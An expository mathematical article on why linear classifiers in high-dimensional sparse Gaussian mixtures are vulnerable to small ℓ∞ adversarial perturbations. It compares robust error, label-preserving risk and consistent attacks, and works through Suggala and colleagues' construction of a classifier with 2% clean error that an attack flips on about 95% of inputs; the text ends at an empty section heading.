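# High-dimensional sparse Gaussian mixtures and the fragility of linear classifiers

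## The model, the classifier and three ways to measure an attack

A linear classifier can misclassify only about 2% of ordinary inputs and still switch its answer on about 95% of them when each coordinate changes by roughly a tenth of the noise. This happens even in a sparse Gaussian mixture, a standard statistical model in which two classes of data form round clouds whose centres differ in only a few of many coordinates.

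Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples, and the alteration a perturbation. The subject became prominent in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changing an image too slightly for the eye to notice could make a deep neural network misclassify it. Linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) works out how often they occur when the data are Gaussian.

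### The sparse Gaussian mixture

Each example consists of an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the input follows N(yμ, σ²I), meaning that x equals yμ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The two classes are therefore centred at μ and −μ. The noise level σ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

The mixture is sparse when μ is nonzero in only k of the d coordinates, which are called the relevant features. In the other d−k, the irrelevant features, both classes have the same distribution, so these features don't help predict the label. Shi and Ding give the example of a 19 × 19 grey-scale image in which every cell is random noise, but the centre cell tends towards white for one class and black for the other.

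A linear classifier has a weight for each coordinate. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the products to get a score wᵀx, and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. (Linear classifiers in general also add a constant to the score, but with equally likely classes centred at μ and −μ the best constant is zero.)

Which weights are best? By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input x belongs to class +1 is

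1 / (1 + exp(−2μᵀx/σ²)).

This exceeds one half exactly when μᵀx is positive. The classifier with the lowest possible error, called the optimal rule or Bayes rule, is therefore sign(μᵀx). Its weights are μ, so it gives the irrelevant features no weight.

The optimal rule's clean error is its error rate on unperturbed inputs. For an input of class +1, the score μᵀx is ‖μ‖₂², where ‖μ‖₂ is the length of μ, plus a Gaussian term with standard deviation σ‖μ‖₂. The rule errs when that term falls below −‖μ‖₂², which happens with probability Φ(−‖μ‖₂/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. The ratio ‖μ‖₂/σ is the signal strength, which is half the distance between the class centres in units of σ. Shi and Ding note that at a signal strength of 3, the optimal rule errs on about 0.1% of inputs. The formula does not depend on the dimension d, so adding irrelevant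 features does not increase the optimal rule's clean error.

The running example from here on has 10 equal relevant features and 10,000 irrelevant ones, with σ = 1 and ‖μ‖₂² = 2 + 2√2 ≈ 4.83. This value of ‖μ‖₂² comes from a proof in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019), which constructed the classifier behind the opening numbers. The signal strength is 2.197, and the optimal rule's clean error is Φ(−2.197) ≈ 1.4%. Each relevant feature has a mean of about ±0.695, so a classifier that used just one of them would err on about 24% of inputs. Adding the ten weak signals together reduces the error to 1.4%, and an attacker can exploit the same kind of addition.

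Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, credit Schmidt and colleagues with proposing the Gaussian mixture for robustness theory in 2018. This toy model is attractive because every quantity of interest has a formula. For photographs, nobody knows the optimal rule, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that perturbed points usually have no labels. In the mixture, the optimal rule is known and can label any point, including perturbed ones. One can also add thousands of irrelevant features without changing what separates the classes, so if an attack then does more damage, the irrelevant features are the cause.

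The model's drawback is that it does not closely resemble real data. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) say in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that their impossibility results, and others like them, cover specific distributions and not those that generate images or voices. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, are more hopeful because simple Gaussian models often predict the behaviour of more complex high-dimensional data surprisingly well. Both views can be right, since a toy model can establish that a mechanism is enough to make a classifier fragile, but only experiments can show whether that mechanism makes a particular image classifier fragile.

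### How large is a small change?

Whether a perturbation is small depends on how we measure its size, and the usual measures differ widely in high dimension. We can compare them on the vector (4, −2, 2, 1).

- Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9.
- Its ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5.
- Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value, 4.

The three norms are fairly close for a vector of four numbers. But if each of 10,000 coordinates changes by 0.1, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 10 and an ℓ1 norm of 1,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an ℓ∞ limit models many tiny coordinate changes, whereas an ℓ2 limit restricts the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation.

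A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 10 is more than twice as long as the distance between the class centres in the running example, which is 2‖μ‖₂ ≈ 4.4. But it is small compared with the noise in an input, which has a typical length of √d, here about 100. Shi and Ding argue for comparing perturbations with the noise. They say that a perturbation shorter than the average noise is generally hard to detect, and that a random perturbation of length 5.7 is hardly visible in their 19 × 19 image. But they also point out that a shift of 2‖μ‖₂ straight along the signal direction turns one class exactly into the other, and no classifier can defend against that. Two perturbations of equal length can therefore have completely different effects on the class, which suggests that a limit on size alone may not be the right definition of an attack.

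The budget ε is the largest perturbation, measured in a stated norm, that the attacker may use. A perturbation δ changes a linear classifier's score by wᵀδ whatever the input, so the attacker wants the largest wᵀδ that the budget allows. For a budget of 1, this maximum is the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖\*.

Suppose the weights are (4, −2, 2, 1) and the attacker has a budget of 1. If the budget is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can move every coordinate by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign and gain 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9, the ℓ1 norm of the weights. In the ℓ2 norm, the best perturbation is parallel to the weights, (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and gains 5, the ℓ2 norm of the weights. In the ℓ1 norm, the best perturbation moves only the first coordinate and gains 4, the ℓ∞ norm of the weights.

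A budget of ε multiplies these gains by ε, so an attack that flips the classifier's answer on x exists when ε‖w‖\* is at least |wᵀx|, a condition that Vilucchio and colleagues state for general norms. Equivalently, the distance from x to the decision boundary, in the attacker's norm, is |wᵀx|/‖w‖\*. When the perturbation is small in the ℓ∞ norm, the ℓ1 norm of the weights determines how much damage it can do, and that norm can be large even if the weights are tiny, provided there are enough of them.

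### What counts as a successful attack

In all the definitions below, the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the input. The perturbation can therefore differ from one input to the next, as *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) states explicitly.

The most common measure is the **robust error**, the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier's answer differ from the label y. It equals the clean error when the budget is zero and never decreases as the budget grows. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still defines worst-case risk this way. The measure is practical because it requires only labelled examples and a classifier.

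Near the true boundary, robust error can count a justified change of answer as a mistake. Suppose an input in the running example has label +1 and score μᵀx = 0.3. By the formula above, an input with this score belongs to class +1 with probability 65%. If the attacker lowers each of the ten relevant features by 0.097, the ℓ∞ budget behind the opening numbers, the score drops by 0.67 to −0.37. An input with this new score belongs to class +1 with probability 32%, so the optimal rule is right to change its answer to −1. This still counts as a mistake because robust error is computed with the original label.

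Suggala and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the definition. If two nearby points belong to different classes, a classifier that labels both correctly must give them different labels. A measure that penalises this change will make accuracy and robustness seem to conflict when they need not. As examples, they use images from a 2018 study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, in which small perturbations changed what the picture showed.

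The old definition, which Diochnos and colleagues call "corrupted instance", has some merit. If the task is to recover what the input was before somebody tampered with it, the original label is the right standard, even where the tampering has made the task hopeless. Robust error measures how well a classifier can do that task, but people are wrong to read it as a measure of the classifier's own defects.

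For that purpose Suggala and colleagues bring in a reference rule, which on images would be human vision and in the mixture is the optimal rule sign(μᵀx). Their **label-preserving adversarial risk** is the probability that some perturbation within the budget satisfies three conditions:

1. the classifier agreed with the reference rule on the original input;
2. the reference rule gives the same answer on the perturbed input as before;
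3. the classifier does not.

In this example the second condition fails, so nothing counts against the optimal rule. Its label-preserving risk is zero at any budget, because no perturbation can both change its answer and leave it unchanged. Suggala and colleagues prove that, with an optimal rule as the reference, any classifier that minimises clean error plus a multiple of this risk is also optimal. They conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The proof is sound, but much of the conclusion comes from choosing an optimal rule as the reference.

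The definition has two other drawbacks. First, a classifier that contradicts the reference rule on every input also has a risk of zero, because the first condition never holds, so the risk means little without the clean error. Second, the definition requires a reference rule. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes in its survey of definitions that asking whether the target's label stays constant explicitly assumes that a ground truth exists. The mixture model needs no extra assumption to supply that ground truth.

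Vilucchio and colleagues require **consistent attacks** to leave the reference score itself unchanged, not just its sign. Their data differ slightly from the mixture, since they come from a single Gaussian cloud that a linear rule divides into two classes, but the definition carries over directly. In the mixture, a perturbation is consistent when μᵀδ = 0. This requirement is natural because the probability of each class depends on x only through μᵀx. A consistent attack therefore leaves the class probabilities unchanged, whereas a label-preserving attack can lower the probability of the more likely class from 99% to 51%. Shi and Ding had proposed a similar constraint in 2019, with a separate allowance for movement along the signal direction. If that allowance is zero, only perturbations with μᵀδ = 0 remain.

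The same borderline input shows how the definitions divide. Suppose that some classifier answers +1 on it before the perturbation and −1 afterwards.

| What the attacker changes | μᵀx afterwards | Probability of class +1 | Counts towards robust error? | Counts towards label-preserving risk? | Consistent attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features, by the full budget | −0.37 | 32% | Yes | No | No |
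| Relevant features, by less | 0.10 | 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Irrelevant features only | 0.30 | 65% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows are nested. A perturbation that leaves the score μᵀx unchanged also leaves its sign unchanged, so a consistent attack on a prediction that agreed with the reference always counts as label-preserving. A successful label-preserving attack changes the classifier's prediction, so either the original or the new prediction must differ from y, and the attack also counts toward robust error. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a lower bound on label-preserving vulnerability and robust error as an upper bound.

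Other papers classify the definitions differently. Diochnos and colleagues group them by whether they compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the original prediction, the true label of the original input (robust error), or the true label of the perturbed input. They favour the last. All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on the original inputs and small perturbations never change the true label. The second condition cannot hold exactly in a Gaussian mixture, because the components overlap and some inputs always lie close to the boundary.

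The choice of measure matters less under an ℓ∞ budget than under an ℓ2 budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.097 in the running example, an attacker can move μᵀx by at most 0.67, and only about 2.3% of inputs lie that close to the true boundary. No permitted perturbation changes the optimal rule's answer on the rest, so the choice of measure cannot explain an attack that succeeds on 95% of inputs. With an ℓ2 budget of about 9.7, the length of the largest perturbation the ℓ∞ budget permits, the attacker can move μᵀx by 21, while its typical absolute value is about 5. Almost every input can then cross into the other class, so the robust error of the optimal rule itself is close to 100%.

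## Exact formulas: how many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier's clean and robust errors have exact formulas in the Gaussian mixture. The clean error depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, while the damage an attacker can do depends on the weights' dual norm. A classifier is fragile when the dual norm is much larger than the ℓ2 norm.

### The two error rates

A linear classifier is right about an input when its score wᵀx has the same sign as the label y, so that the product y·wᵀx is positive. Since x is yμ plus noise, this product equals wᵀμ plus a weighted sum of the noise in the d coordinates. A sum of independent Gaussian terms is itself Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances, here σ²(w₁² + … + w_d²) = σ²‖w‖₂². The product therefore has mean wᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ in both classes, and it falls below zero with probability

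clean error = Φ(−wᵀμ / (σ‖w‖₂)).

An attacker adds a perturbation δ. For an input of class +1, this changes the product by w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d, which the attacker wants to make as negative as possible. As in the earlier example with four weights, the best ℓ∞ attack moves every coordinate by the full ε, here against the sign of its weight. This includes coordinates with tiny weights, because ε limits each coordinate separately and moving one less would not let another move more. For class −1, the attacker moves every coordinate in the opposite direction.

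The total loss is ε‖w‖\*, which for an ℓ∞ budget is ε‖w‖₁. The attack succeeds if the product was below ε‖w‖\* to begin with, which gives

robust error = Φ((ε‖w‖\* − wᵀμ) / (σ‖w‖₂)).

Shi and Ding derive this formula for all ℓp norms with p from 1 to ∞, and also for classifiers that add a constant to the score. The best perturbation depends on the label but not on the rest of the input, so one fixed pattern works against a whole class. Inputs differ in how large a change they can withstand because they lie at different distances from the boundary. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a change of twice that distance, 2|wᵀx|/‖w‖₁ in every coordinate, reverses the sign of the score without changing its magnitude.

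In the running example, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.097 flips 95% of another classifier's answers but only raises the optimal rule's error from 1.4% to 2.9%.

### Why many small weights are dangerous

The formulas are easier to compare after dividing through by σ‖w‖₂. Let M = wᵀμ/(σ‖w‖₂), the average margin by which the classifier is right, in units of the noise in its score. Then

clean error = Φ(−M), and robust error = Φ((ε/σ)·(‖w‖\*/‖w‖₂) − M).

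Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes neither error. M is at most the signal strength ‖μ‖₂/σ, and only positive multiples of the optimal rule reach that maximum. The attacker's advantage is the ratio ‖w‖\*/‖w‖₂.

Suppose that m weights all have the same absolute value c and the rest are zero. The ℓ2 norm is then c√m and the ℓ1 norm is cm, which is √m times as large. The norms differ because ordinary noise pushes the score up in some coordinates and down in others. These pushes partly cancel, so their total effect grows only as √m, whereas the attacker makes every coordinate push the same way and the total grows as m.

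The robust error reaches 50% when the attacker's budget is ε = Mσ‖w‖₂/‖w‖\*. The table assumes σ = 1 and M = 2, so the clean error is 2.3% in every row.

| Coordinates with equal weights | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2 | 2,000 |
| m | Mσ·m^(−1/2) | Mσ | Mσ·m^(1/2) |

Spreading the weights makes a classifier more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, less vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks, and no more or less vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ1 constraint limits the total size of the changes across all coordinates, so an attacker gains no advantage by changing many of them.

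The table holds M fixed, but in a sparse mixture, spreading the weights over more features also lowers M. In the running example, a classifier with weights of equal size on all 10,010 features, and the correct signs on the relevant ones, has M ≈ 0.07 and misclassifies 47% of clean inputs, which is close to random guessing.

Much less weight on the irrelevant features is still enough to do harm. If we scale the optimal rule's weights to an ℓ2 norm of 1 and move 1% of the squared norm to the irrelevant features in equal parts, each relevant weight is about 0.315 and each irrelevant weight is 0.001 in absolute value. The clean error rises from 1.40% to 1.44%, a change too small to detect with a test set of ordinary size. But the relevant weights contribute only 3.1 to the ℓ1 norm, while the irrelevant weights contribute 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. As a result, the ℓ∞ budget that produces 50% robust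 error falls from 0.695 to 0.166. At a budget of 0.097, the robust error is 18%, compared with 2.9% for the optimal rule.

More generally, moving a share s of the squared norm to m irrelevant features multiplies M by √(1−s), which reduces it by a fraction of about s/2 when s is small. The ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm rises to at least √(sm). The reduction in M does not depend on m, but the attacker's gain grows with m. The classifier constructed by Suggala and colleagues, which produced the 95% figure in the opening, moves a larger share in the same way.

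### Random noise of the same size

If an attacker doesn't know the weights and changes every coordinate by +ε or −ε at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel. The change in the score averages zero and has standard deviation ε‖w‖₂. This is almost the same as slightly increasing the standard deviation of the existing noise, from σ to √(σ² + ε²).

With 10,000 equal weights, M = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, random changes raise the error from 2.28% to about 2.33%. The aligned attack at the same ε moves the score 100 times as far and causes an error on practically every input. Even random changes ten times as large, equal in size to the noise, would raise the error only to about 8%. Testing a classifier with random noise therefore doesn't show whether it can withstand an aligned attack.

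Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this result for ℓ2 lengths. They compared the shortest perturbation that flips a linear classifier's answer with the longest perturbation in a random direction that flips it with at most a chosen probability p, below 1/12. The random perturbation is longer by a factor between √d/√(2 ln(2/p)) and √d/√(1 − 12p). For p = 1%, this factor is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d.

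The factor of √d arises because a random direction in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along w, and only movement along w brings an input closer to the boundary. This argument doesn't depend on how the data are distributed, so the result should hold for real images too. Fawzi and colleagues measured the gap on handwritten 4s and 5s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Their linear classifier erred on 7.0% of test images. On average, a perturbation of length 0.08 along w was enough to flip its answer, while random perturbations could reach a length of 0.97 before 1% of them flipped it. The second length is about 12 times the first, which matches the ratio of √784/2.33 ≈ 12 predicted by treating a random direction's component along w as Gaussian.

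The same experiment included two polynomial classifiers, which the theorem does not cover. Their gaps were similar, at about 11 (2.15 against 0.19) and 10 (2.51 against 0.24).

### The ℓ2 formula and a stricter kind of attack

For an ℓ2 budget, the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm, so the ratio ‖w‖\*/‖w‖₂ is always 1 and the robust error is Φ(ε/σ − M). The weights affect this error only through M. The optimal rule has the largest M, so it has the lowest ℓ2 robust error and the lowest clean error of all linear classifiers.

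Shi and Ding checked the formula in simulations with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a method that looks for a boundary far from the nearest training examples of both classes. They drew 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples with 361 features, only one of which was relevant, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each setting. The observed error rates agreed closely with the formula.

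Shi and Ding let the ℓ2 budget grow as √d because they think a defence should withstand perturbations comparable to the noise. Under the formula, the signal strength must then also grow as √d for a low robust error, although a constant signal strength is enough for a low clean error. Fawzi and colleagues found a related limit without assuming Gaussian data. For balanced classes and a classifier with no constant term, the average ℓ2 distance to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means, plus a term proportional to the clean error.

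When the ℓ∞ budget is the size of the largest noise coordinate, Shi and Ding find that the signal strength must grow at least as fast as √(log d), and they call ℓ∞ robustness the easiest to achieve. That ranking depends on the classifier's weights. Their lower bound uses the smallest possible ratio of the weights' ℓ1 norm to their ℓ2 norm, which is 1 and occurs only when all the weight is on a single coordinate. If all d weights are equal, the ratio is √d and the requirement becomes √(d log d), slightly more than for ℓ2.

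Most of what the ℓ2 robust error counts is movement along the signal, which is why Shi and Ding limit that movement separately. Their **strong adversarial example** is a perturbation with ℓ2 length at most ε that moves the input by at most a along the direction of μ and still changes the classifier's answer. (They write δ for this allowance a.) Let θ be the angle between the weights and μ, so that M = (‖μ‖₂/σ)·cos θ. The best strong attack uses as much of the allowance as helps and spends the rest of its length at right angles to μ. It moves the input towards the boundary by

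g = b cos θ + √(ε² − b²) sin θ, where b is the smaller of a and ε cos θ.

The corresponding error rate, which includes clean mistakes, is Φ(g/σ − M). For the optimal rule, θ is zero, so movement at right angles to μ has no effect and the attacker gains only a. For any other linear classifier, the second term grows with ε. If a is zero, as in a consistent attack, g is ε sin θ.

Shi and Ding's 19 × 19 image example has ‖μ‖₂ = 4, ε = 5.7 and a = 1.2. With these values, the formulas give the following rates for the optimal rule and for a classifier whose weights are at an angle of about 18° to the optimal weights (cos θ = 0.95).

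| | Optimal rule | Deviation of 18° |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| ℓ2 robust error | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Error under strong attacks | 0.3% | 18% |

Both classifiers do very badly under the ordinary ℓ2 measure, and almost equally so. The stricter measure separates them because it excludes most of the damage that even the optimal rule can't avoid. Shi and Ding calculate that when ε grows as √d, a classifier approaches the best possible strong-attack error only if its angle shrinks faster than 1/√d. It approaches the best clean error as long as the angle shrinks to zero, however slowly. Training for ordinary accuracy therefore does little to make the weights as precise as this kind of robustness requires.

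### The linear explanation

The idea that many tiny changes add up comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to make deep networks vulnerable. The usual guess at the time was that these networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts from the precision of the input. An 8-bit image records brightness in steps of 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. But if the average absolute weight is c, an attack that shifts each of the d coordinates by ε, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, moves the score by εcd. This shift grows in proportion to d, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. The paper compares this to "accidental steganography", since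 the classifier responds to a faint signal aligned with its weights and overlooks much stronger signals that are not. It also notes that noise with mean zero does little, because its expected effect on the score is zero.

The robust-error formula gives the number of pixels such an attack needs. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise in each pixel is independent with standard deviation 0.2, and M = 2. For a change of 1/255 per pixel to cause 50% error, the classifier must spread its weight evenly over (2 × 0.2 × 255)² ≈ 10,400 pixels, about the number in a 102 × 102 image.

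Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same mechanism applies approximately to deep networks. Their fast gradient sign method, which they tested on images, moves each pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient, to increase the network's loss. They pointed out that the method is exact for logistic regression, a common way of training a linear classifier, where it reduces the classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁.

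### Objections to the linear explanation

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the argument considers only how the attack's effect grows with dimension. If weights and pixels keep the same typical values as an image grows, the ordinary score wᵀx also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so the attack is no stronger relative to it. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, adding a little noise at both sizes. Linear SVMs misclassified 2.7% of images at either size. Raising the error rate to 99% took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have more than fifty times as many pixels.

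In the formula, the effect of adding coordinates depends on what they contain. If m coordinates have weights of equal absolute value, the attacker's gain grows in proportion to m.

- If every new coordinate carries as much signal as the old ones, wᵀμ also grows as m. The budget that cancels the signal is then the signal per coordinate, however many there are. Enlarged digits are close to this case.
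- If a fixed total signal ‖μ‖₂ is spread more and more thinly, wᵀμ grows only as √m, and the budget shrinks as 1/√m.
- If the new coordinates carry no signal at all, wᵀμ does not grow. The noise in the score grows as √m, so the classifier has to shrink the new weights to stay accurate. Weights of size 1/√m keep that noise constant, but their ℓ1 norm still grows as √m.

Tanay and Griffin refute the claim that dimension alone makes a linear classifier fragile. Their enlarged images do not cover the third case, which includes the sparse mixture.

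They also constructed a problem with 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the noisy half weights near zero and classified new images perfectly. Moving an image along these weights towards the other class turns the right half grey and eventually produces a real image of that class. This shows that high dimension alone doesn't guarantee adversarial examples, even with 5,000 irrelevant features, because the classifier may ignore those features. Classifiers may not ignore them in problems with a weaker signal, since here each of the 5,000 pixels in the right half is enough to identify the class.

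High dimension is not always necessary for a linear classifier to be fragile. Tanay and Griffin consider data that vary very little in some direction, and tilt the classifier's boundary so that its weight vector points mostly along that direction. In one two-dimensional example, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Changing the tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle reclassifies only 0.2% of the data, yet it brings the boundary very close to almost every point.

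The argument depends on a direction of low variance, which the mixture's round clouds don't have. In the mixture, turning the weights away from μ always lowers accuracy, through the factor cos θ. Since the ℓ1 norm is at most √d times the ℓ2 norm, no ℓ∞ attack with a budget below Mσ/√d can raise the error to 50%. With M = 2, an attack that changes each coordinate by σ/10 therefore needs at least 400 coordinates to do this. High dimension is necessary for this kind of fragility in the mixture, but not sufficient.

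Other objections concern deep networks. Tanay and Griffin observe that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool a deep network on photographs look like faint random noise. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined network outputs, which are made up of linear pieces, along straight lines through an input. A line in the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than one in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does refute the idea that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece, but the slope may change little from piece to piece, so the network could still be roughly linear over the whole distance. Both error formulas remain exact for linear classifiers.

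A last objection is that the classifier only looks fragile because the perturbations are allowed to be so large. The ℓ2 length that an ℓ∞ limit allows grows as ε√d, while the distance between the class centres stays the same. With enough coordinates, a perturbation can be long enough to carry an input from one class into the other.

For a signal spread over all coordinates, the objection is correct. If the running example's signal were divided equally among 10,000 features, each would have a mean of only 0.022. Changing every coordinate by 0.044 would then turn one class exactly into the other, and no classifier could withstand that. In the sparse version, an attacker with a budget of 0.097 can move the ten relevant features by a combined length of only 0.31, while the class centres are 4.4 apart. Adding irrelevant features makes the total change longer but doesn't increase that 0.31. The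 extra length can change the output only of a classifier that gives weight to the irrelevant features.

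## A classifier with 2% clean error that almost any input can flip

Small weights on irrelevant features barely reduce a linear classifier's accuracy, but an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of them at once. Suggala and colleagues proved this for a specific classifier that is nearly as accurate as the optimal rule. An attack that has no effect on the optimal rule changes this classifier's answer on at least 95% of inputs.

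### The construction and the proof

For a sparse mixture with σ = 1, the constructed classifier gives the k relevant features the same weights as the optimal rule, μ. It gives each of the d−k irrelevant features a weight of +1/√(d−k) or −1/√(d−k), and the choice of signs doesn't matter. In the running example, the ten relevant weights are about ±0.695 and the 10,000 irrelevant weights are ±0.01.

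Theorem 6 of *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* is that, if the signal strength is above a certain constant, this classifier has two properties:

- Its clean error is at most 2 percentage points higher than the optimal rule's.
- With an ℓ∞ budget of 2‖μ‖₂²/√(d−k) or more, its label-preserving adversarial risk is at least 95%, with the optimal rule as the reference.

The proof takes four steps. They describe an input of class +1, and for class −1 the same argument works with the signs reversed.

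1. The squares of the irrelevant weights add up to 1, so ‖w‖₂² = ‖μ‖₂² + 1. The irrelevant features have mean zero and contribute only noise. The score wᵀx is therefore Gaussian with mean ‖μ‖₂² and standard deviation √(‖μ‖₂² + 1).
2. The clean error is Φ(−‖μ‖₂²/√(‖μ‖₂² + 1)). Suggala and colleagues choose the signal so that this fraction equals 2, which happens when ‖μ‖₂² = 2 + 2√2. The clean error is then Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%, against 1.4% for the optimal rule.
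3. The attacker moves every irrelevant feature by ε against the sign of its weight and leaves the relevant features alone. This lowers the score by ε(d−k)/√(d−k) = ε√(d−k), which is 2‖μ‖₂² at the stated budget. The optimal rule's score μᵀx doesn't change, so its answer doesn't either.
4. The classifier's answer switches from +1 to −1 if its score was between 0 and 2‖μ‖₂². These limits are two standard deviations below and above the mean, so the probability is Φ(2) − Φ(−2) ≈ 95.4%.

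In the running example, the budget is 9.66/100 ≈ 0.097, about a tenth of the noise in each coordinate. The attack moves the average score of class +1 from 4.83 to −4.83 without changing its spread, so the classifier now misclassifies inputs as often as it classified them correctly before. Half the budget, 0.048, moves the average score to zero and flips about 48% of inputs. Without an attack, this classifier would make about 23 mistakes on a test set of 1,000 inputs, and the optimal rule would make about 14.

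Suggala and colleagues check only one signal strength, but the result also holds for stronger signals. The fraction in step 2 grows with ‖μ‖₂, so more of the scores fall between the limits in step 4, and the excess clean error stays below 2 points. At a signal strength of 3, for example, the clean error is 0.22%, compared with an optimal 0.13%, and the attack flips over 99% of inputs. But the attack needs a larger budget, 0.18 for 10,000 irrelevant features.

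Step 4 also needs a small correction. The proof counts every input that the classifier got right, but label-preserving risk counts only inputs on which the classifier and the optimal rule agreed before the attack. The proof therefore wrongly includes the inputs that the classifier got right and the optimal rule gets wrong, about 0.4% of all inputs. It also omits the 1.0% that both rules get wrong, even though they agree there and the attacker can flip nearly all of these inputs by pushing in the opposite direction. Applying the definition exactly gives about 96.1% for this attack (a recalculation, not a figure from the paper), so the stated 95% still holds as a lower bound.

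### Where the damage comes from

The irrelevant features hold about 17% of the constructed classifier's squared weight (1 out of 5.83), too little to add much noise to the score. But they hold about 94% of its absolute weight (100 out of 106.95), which is what an ℓ∞ attacker exploits.

Weights of size 1/√(d−k) on the d−k irrelevant features add the same total noise however many of these features there are. In Shi and Ding's terms, the angle between the weight vector and μ is about 24° in any dimension.

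The error formulas give the budget at which each classifier's robust error reaches 50% in the running example.

| Norm of the budget | Optimal rule | Constructed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.695 | 0.045 |
| ℓ2 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| ℓ1 | 6.95 | 6.95 |

The constructed classifier is about fifteen times as fragile as the optimal rule under an ℓ∞ budget, slightly more fragile under an ℓ2 budget, and no more fragile at this error level under an ℓ1 budget. An ℓ1 attacker exploits the largest weight, which is 0.695 in both classifiers.

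### What sparsity contributes

When an attacker can change every feature and use the full budget of 0.097, the constructed classifier has a robust error of 98.9%, compared with 2.9% for the optimal rule. The data therefore allow a robust classifier, which is also the most accurate one.

This gap depends on sparsity. The attacker can lower the optimal rule's score by ε‖μ‖₁, which is at most ε√k·‖μ‖₂ and equals it when the relevant features are equally strong. At the budget of Theorem 6, the optimal rule's robust error is therefore at most

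Φ(−‖μ‖₂·(1 − 2‖μ‖₂·√(k/(d−k)))).

The ratio √(k/(d−k)) determines how much accuracy the optimal rule loses. The next table keeps the ten relevant features of the running example and varies the number of irrelevant ones. In every row, the constructed classifier has a clean error of 2.3% and a label-preserving risk of at least 95%.

| Irrelevant features | √(k/(d−k)) | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 length of the attack | Optimal rule's robust error |
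|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.97 | 9.7 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.097 | 9.7 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.0097 | 9.7 | 1.5% |

With only 100 irrelevant features, the budget is larger than the mean of each relevant feature, and an attacker can defeat the optimal rule as well. The same would be true with 1,000 relevant features and 10,000 irrelevant ones, because the ratio is unchanged. With a million irrelevant features, an attacker can defeat the constructed classifier by changing each coordinate by less than 1% of the noise, and changes that small barely affect the optimal rule.

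*Adversarial robustness for latent models* describes a similar effect in a related mixture, where the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface in d dimensions and the perturbation is bounded in the ℓ2 norm. As d/k grows, the difference between the optimal rule's robust and clean error goes to zero.

The proof of Theorem 6 does not use sparsity, so the 95% holds even if half of the features are relevant. But in that case the optimal rule also has a high robust error, so both classifiers would look fragile by that measure alone. When only a few features are relevant, robust error shows the difference between them without a reference rule.

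The attack is small only in the ℓ∞ norm. Its ℓ2 length is ε√(d−k) = 2‖μ‖₂² ≈ 9.7 in every row, but it is perpendicular to μ, so it doesn't move the input towards the other class. This length is about 10% of the typical noise length with 10,000 irrelevant features and about 1% with a million.

### Why being nearly optimal is not enough

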